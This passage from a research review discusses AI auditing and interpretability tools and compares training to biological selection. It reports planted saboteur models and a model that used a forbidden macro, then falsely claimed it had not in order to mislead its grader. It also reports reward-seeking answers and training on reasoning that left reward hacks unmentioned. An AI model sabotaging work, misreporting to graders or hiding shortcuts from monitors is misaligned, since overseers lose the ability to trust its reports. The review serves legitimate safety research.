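An auditor who wrongly accused three clean models in four could therefore still have passed this test by luck.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, so the other two saboteurs did not stand out in the average scores. Summaries of single conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the agent left these examples out of its overall report. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The saboteurs were easier to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide, and because they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

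### Readable traces of narrow training

The main objection to these games is that planting a behaviour may make it unnaturally easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours, including six that Turner's group had made broadly misaligned. They ran each model and its ancestor on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words and used it to steer the model. When steered, for example, a model with planted false beliefs about baking wrote about cakes when they asked it for something else.

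An agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. This standard was fairly lenient, since naming the topic was often enough. When the standard required a detailed description, the rates were 30 per cent with the results and 1 per cent without them.

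Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerned the same theme, so a model could lower its loss by representing that theme whatever the text was about. In three models, they replaced the component of the activations along the average difference with the ancestor's component. The loss on the training documents rose in all three, as it should if the models were using this shortcut. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of them, so the shortcut was harmful there. Making the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen activations had little effect on the training documents' loss.

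Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. This is the best evidence for the objection, because a fault that arises in ordinary training would probably be mixed with many other changes.

Minder and colleagues recommend adding unrelated text to the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten planted documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts no agent could reliably name the subject. But training then also implanted the facts less firmly, especially in a small Llama model. Some of the traces may have disappeared because the models had learned less of the planted material.

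Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to remove this complication. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the habit about equally often. They then tested several interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

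Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the planted behaviour harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and no different in four. Dilution is therefore not a reliable way to make a planted behaviour more realistic.

How the habit was planted mattered much more. Models were often among the hardest to interpret when the researchers had worked the habit into a stage of the original training data. That method is closer to how a fault might arise naturally, so the result supports the objection. Other models learned a habit by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The oracle identified the habit in these models 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between replicates does not explain these gaps. However, the models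 had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Narrow training can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models by a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely next words, improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models whose abilities had recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, its success also correlated with general knowledge, at 0.76. A test may therefore underrate a tool if the model is damaged, as well as overrate it if the model is overfitted.

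The low scores for internal tools in AuditBench do not contradict Minder's 91 per cent, because his method compares a model with its ancestor, whereas most of AuditBench's tools examine only the finished model. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing two models. Such comparisons require access to the ancestor.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to investigate faults that arose in its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

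Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they had predicted the examples from the descriptions before finding any. Removing the examples and training again would show whether they caused the fault.

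In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and this feature influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

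An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line saying it had used none. According to the descriptions, it saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. The causal test used a simpler case in Opus 4.6. Asked for odd numbers, that model gave even ones because the instructions revealed a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the result into a steering direction and applied it. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction. This shows that such descriptions can identify a cause, but it does not confirm the account of Mythos Preview's motive.

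Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, question whether the autoencoder was needed to think of these explanations. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the autoencoder. The team described four of its published cases to two older Claude models without giving the causes. For every case, the correct cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have helped the models. But if good guesses are easy to produce, a tool is more useful for showing which guess is right.

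This is hardest when the explanation concerns something nobody can observe, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for mentions of testing in descriptions from 50 random points in each response. Mentions appeared in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it the other way. Making the questions more realistic never raised the rate.

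For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The method also missed cases, since in one blackmail scenario it detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. The results are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested explanations of unplanted behaviour on a much larger scale. Their system looks for unexpected answers to real users' questions, edits the questions and measures how the answers change. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a function called `randomNum(max, min)` would give numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. The input names evidently misled the model, which made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them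 `a` and `b`.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour, giving it either the conversation alone or the conversation plus an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, they changed its score for Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried.

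The researchers think that planted behaviours are easier cases because they often involve something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually part of the question. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour in most cases but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output made the connection explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

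The comparison excluded steering and ablation, since using either would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. It also covered only behaviours that editing the question could explain. The language switching in Opus 4.6 apparently originated in the training data, so editing a question could not have revealed its cause.

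## How far training resembles selection

Selection and training both change traits that nobody targeted. Mice bred for running have larger hearts, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise dictators. Geneticists can predict correlated responses, such as the larger hearts, with an equation, and one step of gradient descent follows an equation of nearly the same form.

### Two equations for side effects

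In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation from one trait to several:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next. β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait when the others are held constant. G is a grid of numbers whose diagonal gives the heritable variation in each trait. Its other entries show how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another.

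Suppose that G has 1 in both places on the diagonal and 0.8 in the other two, and that selection pulls only on trait A, so β = (0.5, 0). Then

A: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5

B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.4

Trait B changes almost as much as trait A, although nobody selected for it. A negative entry in G instead slows the response to selection. In the hybrid running mice, speed and running time had a genetic correlation of −0.58. If each trait has a variance of 1 and selection favours increases in both with a strength of 0.5, each gains 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.21 per generation, less than half what it would gain if the traits were uncorrelated.

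A small step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs by approximately

Δf ≈ −ηK∇L

Here f lists the outputs of interest and η is the step size. ∇L now gives the change in the loss for each output rather than each parameter, so −∇L takes the place of β. K measures how much the outputs depend on the same parameters. Its entry for two outputs is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's effect on one output multiplied by its effect on the other. The entry is large if the parameters that strongly affect one output also strongly affect the other in the same direction.

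In a hypothetical network with two parameters, raising the first by 1 raises output A by 1 and output B by 0.8, while raising the second by 1 raises B by 0.6 and does not change A. The diagonal entries of K are 1² + 0² = 1 and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the loss falls by 1 for each unit that A rises and does not depend on B, a step with η = 0.5 raises A by 0.5 and B by 0.4, the same changes as in the genetic example.

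The parallel suggests that narrow training has broad effects because the same parameters serve many outputs. It also fits the finding by Li and colleagues that a fault spreads most to questions the original model represents similarly to the training data, since similar activations tend to produce large entries in K. But it does not explain why a model's parameters should connect bad medical advice with villainous talk.

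Both equations also assume that K and G stay constant. K stays nearly constant during training only in extremely wide networks, and in an ordinary network it changes as the network learns new features. G changes as variants spread or disappear. The forecasts are therefore most reliable over a few generations or small training steps, whereas breeders and developers usually want to predict the result of a long process.

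G also differs from K in that it describes differences between individuals, while K describes a single network. G is therefore zero in a population of identical bacteria, which cannot respond to selection until new mutations arise, whereas a single network can respond to training immediately. K's closer counterpart is the tendency of new mutations to change two traits together. If someone added small random numbers to the parameters of many copies of a network, the copies' outputs would vary together in the proportions that K gives.

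### Random changes and directed ones

An obvious objection is that mutations are random, while gradient descent calculates which way to move every parameter. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that this difference can matter less than it seems. They consider a very simple form of evolution, with one network and no population:

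1. Add a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter.
2. Keep the change if the loss does not rise. If it rises by ΔL, keep the change with probability e^(−bΔL), where b sets how strict the test is.
3. Otherwise restore the old parameters. Then repeat.

They prove that, for very small mutations, the average change in a parameter per step is

−(bσ²/2) × (slope of the loss)

which is gradient descent with a step size of bσ²/2. Nothing in the procedure calculates a slope. Harmful mutations fail the test more often than helpful ones, so the surviving changes point downhill on average. If the test rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves in the direction of the gradient, but its average speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

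A single run is also very noisy. If the slope is 3, σ is 0.01 and b is 2, the average change per step is −(2 × 0.0001 ÷ 2) × 3 = −0.0003, while the random part is typically about 0.01, more than 30 times as large. The average change accumulates in proportion to the number of steps and the random part only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the two become equal after about 1,100 steps. Before then, two runs from the same start could easily arrive at different mechanisms, even though their average path is the one that gradient descent would take.

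The proof does not cover most of biology. Whitelam and colleagues point out that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Breeding rats or flies differs even more from their procedure, because it mixes the genes of two parents. A single line of descent in Lenski's bacteria comes closer, but the proof assumes that every mutation is tiny, and some of the important mutations in that line were large. A single duplication, which put *citT* under a new promoter, raised the gene's activity in air from almost nothing to a useful level.

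Mutations are separate events, so the citrate researchers could narrow a list of more than 70 to the two required for full citrate use. Gradient descent changes nearly every parameter slightly at each step, so it leaves no such list. Interpretability researchers must first identify units to test, such as features or circuits, and their choice of units may be wrong.

### Selection among answers

Reinforcement learning resembles selection more closely than other kinds of training, because the model produces many answers and the update makes some of them more common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this. Apart from noise, the change in an answer's probability is proportional to that probability multiplied by a weighted sum of every answer's advantage (roughly, how much better than average it scored). The weights, K, measure how strongly each answer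 is linked to the answer whose probability is changing. An answer can therefore become more likely because related answers scored well.

The equation is close to the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its fitness. But similar equations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) point out in *Fitness and Overfitness* that the replicator equation also describes Bayesian inference, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the latest evidence.

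Researchers can still use the shared mathematics to decide what to look for. In learning theory, an overly complex hypothesis tends to fit noise. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated selection, without mutation, among simple and complex rules for responding to an environment. The best rule in each generation was usually among the most complex, but it was a different complex rule each time. In the long run, rules about as complex as the environment came to dominate, although the simulation did not penalize complexity.

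Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's answers as the population and derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes between generations:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

T is the average level of a trait in the model's answers, s is the trait's score in one answer, and ω is that answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The last term is an average that accounts for changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone.

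If 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average, the share rises to 0.4 × 1.1 = 44 per cent. The covariance between agreement and the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability is 0.04, which accounts for the whole change. This can happen even if the scoring program never checks for agreement, because when hints are usually right, answers that agree with them will usually earn the reward.

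Training can change a trait that isn't rewarded if the trait is correlated with one that is. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", but it is closer to a correlated response than to genetic hitchhiking, which depends on neighbouring positions on a chromosome. They first tested it in an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where the reward depended only on an answer's quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became less common.

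They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts contained hints that were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and only correct answers earned a reward. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and checked how far its choice of a wrong answer followed the hint. Over 100 updates, the sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

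This match is not very impressive, because the Price equation is true by definition. The equation also cannot forecast a change, since calculating ω requires the model as it is after the update. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes the same general point when it calls this way of dividing up a change "an accounting correspondence". The experiment does show that a developer can estimate the terms accurately from a limited sample of answers, and so can see during training which answers are driving an unwanted change.

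For traits inside the network, such as the strength of a feature, the last term is harder to handle because training may change how the model represents the trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the trait at one layer and training only later layers. Model diffing usually involves networks in which every layer may have changed.

A covariance also cannot show whether the reward favours a trait directly or something that goes with it. In a 1982 experiment, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds, and those males had more mating success. This installation test indicates that females favoured the tail itself. Soubki and colleagues cite the experiment but use the species to illustrate hitchhiking, with long-tailed males supposedly doing well only because their tails are a sign of other qualities. The covariance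 between tail length and mating success would have been positive either way. Lande's β is meant to separate the two cases, but it can do so only for traits that someone has measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning in larger systems. The aim is to find and remove the pressures behind misaligned traits, and to replace the mostly qualitative arguments that researchers have relied on so far.

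### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can change what a model writes about a behaviour without reducing the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on this reasoning. Words connected with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts (reward hacks) that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

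Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 per cent. The use of cheating-related words fell much further, so the model may also have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or about ones it considered but did not take.

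The pressure acted on words about shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves, much as the yeast sorter acted on bright particles. A developer who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have concluded that cheating had declined. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model's talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This run served as a control line, so the pressure probably caused the drop in such talk in the main run, although with only one run of each kind the difference could be due to chance.

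Lande's equation describes only part of what happened. The pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, while the reward for finished tasks may have made it take them more often. The averages of these two traits would not reveal that the link between them had weakened. Monitoring depends on that link, because written reasoning is useful to a developer only if a model that takes a shortcut also tends to mention it.

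### Objections to the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Evolution selects genomes, which specify how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and the animal then learns most of its behaviour during its life. Gradient descent sets the network's parameters directly, so in Pope's view it is more like learning within one lifetime. He was mainly disputing forecasts about what goals AI systems will acquire, but the argument also affects how researchers should look for mechanisms.

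On Pope's view, a trained network corresponds to one rat that has learned the maze, not to Tryon's line of bright rats. A researcher should therefore look for changed connections in the rat's brain more than for gene variants. This makes networks seem easier to interpret than selected animals, because the parameters that training has changed are themselves part of the calculation that produces the answer. A gene such as *Cyp6a20* influences fighting less directly, through enzymes, possibly pheromones, and a nervous system, and researchers know that it matters but not how.

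The objection is strong for rats, mice and flies. It is much weaker for bacteria, which have no brain, and in which the newly active gene's protein itself brings in the citrate. Thompson's tone circuit counts against the expectation that direct control of the settings makes interpretation easy. Its 1,800 bits configured the chip directly, with no growth or learning in between, yet Thompson and Layzell could not find what measured the length of a pulse. However, those settings left out the physics of the chip, whereas a network's parameters completely describe its calculation.

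Some defenders of the analogy apply selection to parts of the network rather than the whole. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, takes up a proposal called the behavioral selection model. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and training gives some patterns more influence and others less. Betley argues that describing models in terms closer to how training works could help researchers understand, predict and align them.

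This version answers the objection that training involves only one network, because the competing variants are patterns inside that network. It can also be tested, because a pattern's influence is defined as how much the AI's actions depend on it, which a researcher could estimate by ablation. But it is hard to say where one pattern ends and another begins. Genes have a physical location on a chromosome, and biologists can exchange them between strains, whereas directions and circuits overlap, and many different circuits in one network can pass the same tests.

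Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, describes natural selection and machine learning as two kinds of learning in which credit for good performance feeds back to a circuit's components. He writes that "mostly, we do not know" how similar the resulting circuits are. He knows of no reason why organisms and machines should need very different circuits for fairly simple problems, and he suggests using each as a source of hypotheses about the other. Such hypotheses still need the same tests as any others.

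The remaining differences mostly make the interpretability researcher's work easier. A checkpoint is the exact ancestor of the finished network, while a frozen sample of bacteria may contain only relatives of the cell whose descendants took over. A developer can also record which training examples produced each update, whereas nobody knows what killed most of the flies that left no offspring in a selection experiment. Networks have no chromosomes to carry harmless variants along with useful ones, although shared parameters have a similar effect when they link an irrelevant output to a rewarded one.

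Researchers can also read every activation in a network and change any of them within seconds. The citrate group could not get one piece of DNA into its ancestral strain in 2012, while Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with 1,000 features, one at a time. Testing so many candidates makes base rates more important, because if 2 per cent of irrelevant features pass a test by luck, 1,000 of them will produce about 20 false successes.

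### Controls for trained networks

Since 2025, several groups have measured base rates by applying interpretability tools to untrained networks. Sparse autoencoders are an obvious tool to test because their results look so convincing. Researchers often grade the features these find automatically. One language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. A high score means the predictions were accurate.

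Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from the trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as accurately. Neither measure on its own can therefore show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

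Frank's work on random networks helps explain how this is possible. He fed a signal made of three overlapping waves into a network of 20 randomly connected nodes and left the connections untrained. He fitted only a simple formula that used the nodes' values to predict the signal a short time ahead. The formula predicted well using 7 of the nodes and almost perfectly using all 20. Even without training, a random network can preserve a lot of information about its input.

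A probe may succeed on a random network because the input already contains the information the probe is trained to extract. The usual control with random labels does not reveal this, because only an untrained network shows how much of the probe's success comes from the input. A random transformer also receives real text. If one of its features responds to the word "cheese", a language model can describe that feature perfectly, even though the network cannot do anything useful with it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

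Features in trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. In tests of aggression in flies, arbitrary genes passed at a similarly high rate, but candidates from selected lines passed more often. Researchers need to compare trained and random networks on the same test, and to use a harder test if they find no difference. Steering is a harder test than automatic description because a feature has to change what the model does.

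*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which some parts kept their random starting values. The baselines roughly matched the fully trained autoencoders at probing. The network itself was not randomised, so its activations contained real information, and a largely arbitrary way of dividing them up recovered most of it. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder divides the activations as the network does.

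Interpretability researchers now routinely run installation tests by steering, often in the original model. Fly researchers seldom manage the equivalent. The controls for these tests are less consistent. Nadaf used random directions, but a better control would use directions that come from an unrelated behaviour and carry the same amount of activity.

Replicates are common for small networks and rare for large ones. Soubki and colleagues trained three replicates per condition. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs that all started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9, which served as the reward. The resulting models were very different. One claimed human-like feelings, another became a party loyalist, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense.

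A researcher who studied only one of these models might have mistaken its persona for a general result of self-reward. But the runs were not quite replicates in Lenski's sense, because half of them used a different request for the mark and, more importantly, each model set its own reward. A small early difference could therefore change what the next update favoured and then grow. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. Repeating the 60 runs with marks from one fixed outside judge would show how much of the variety came from chance during training and how much from the changing reward.
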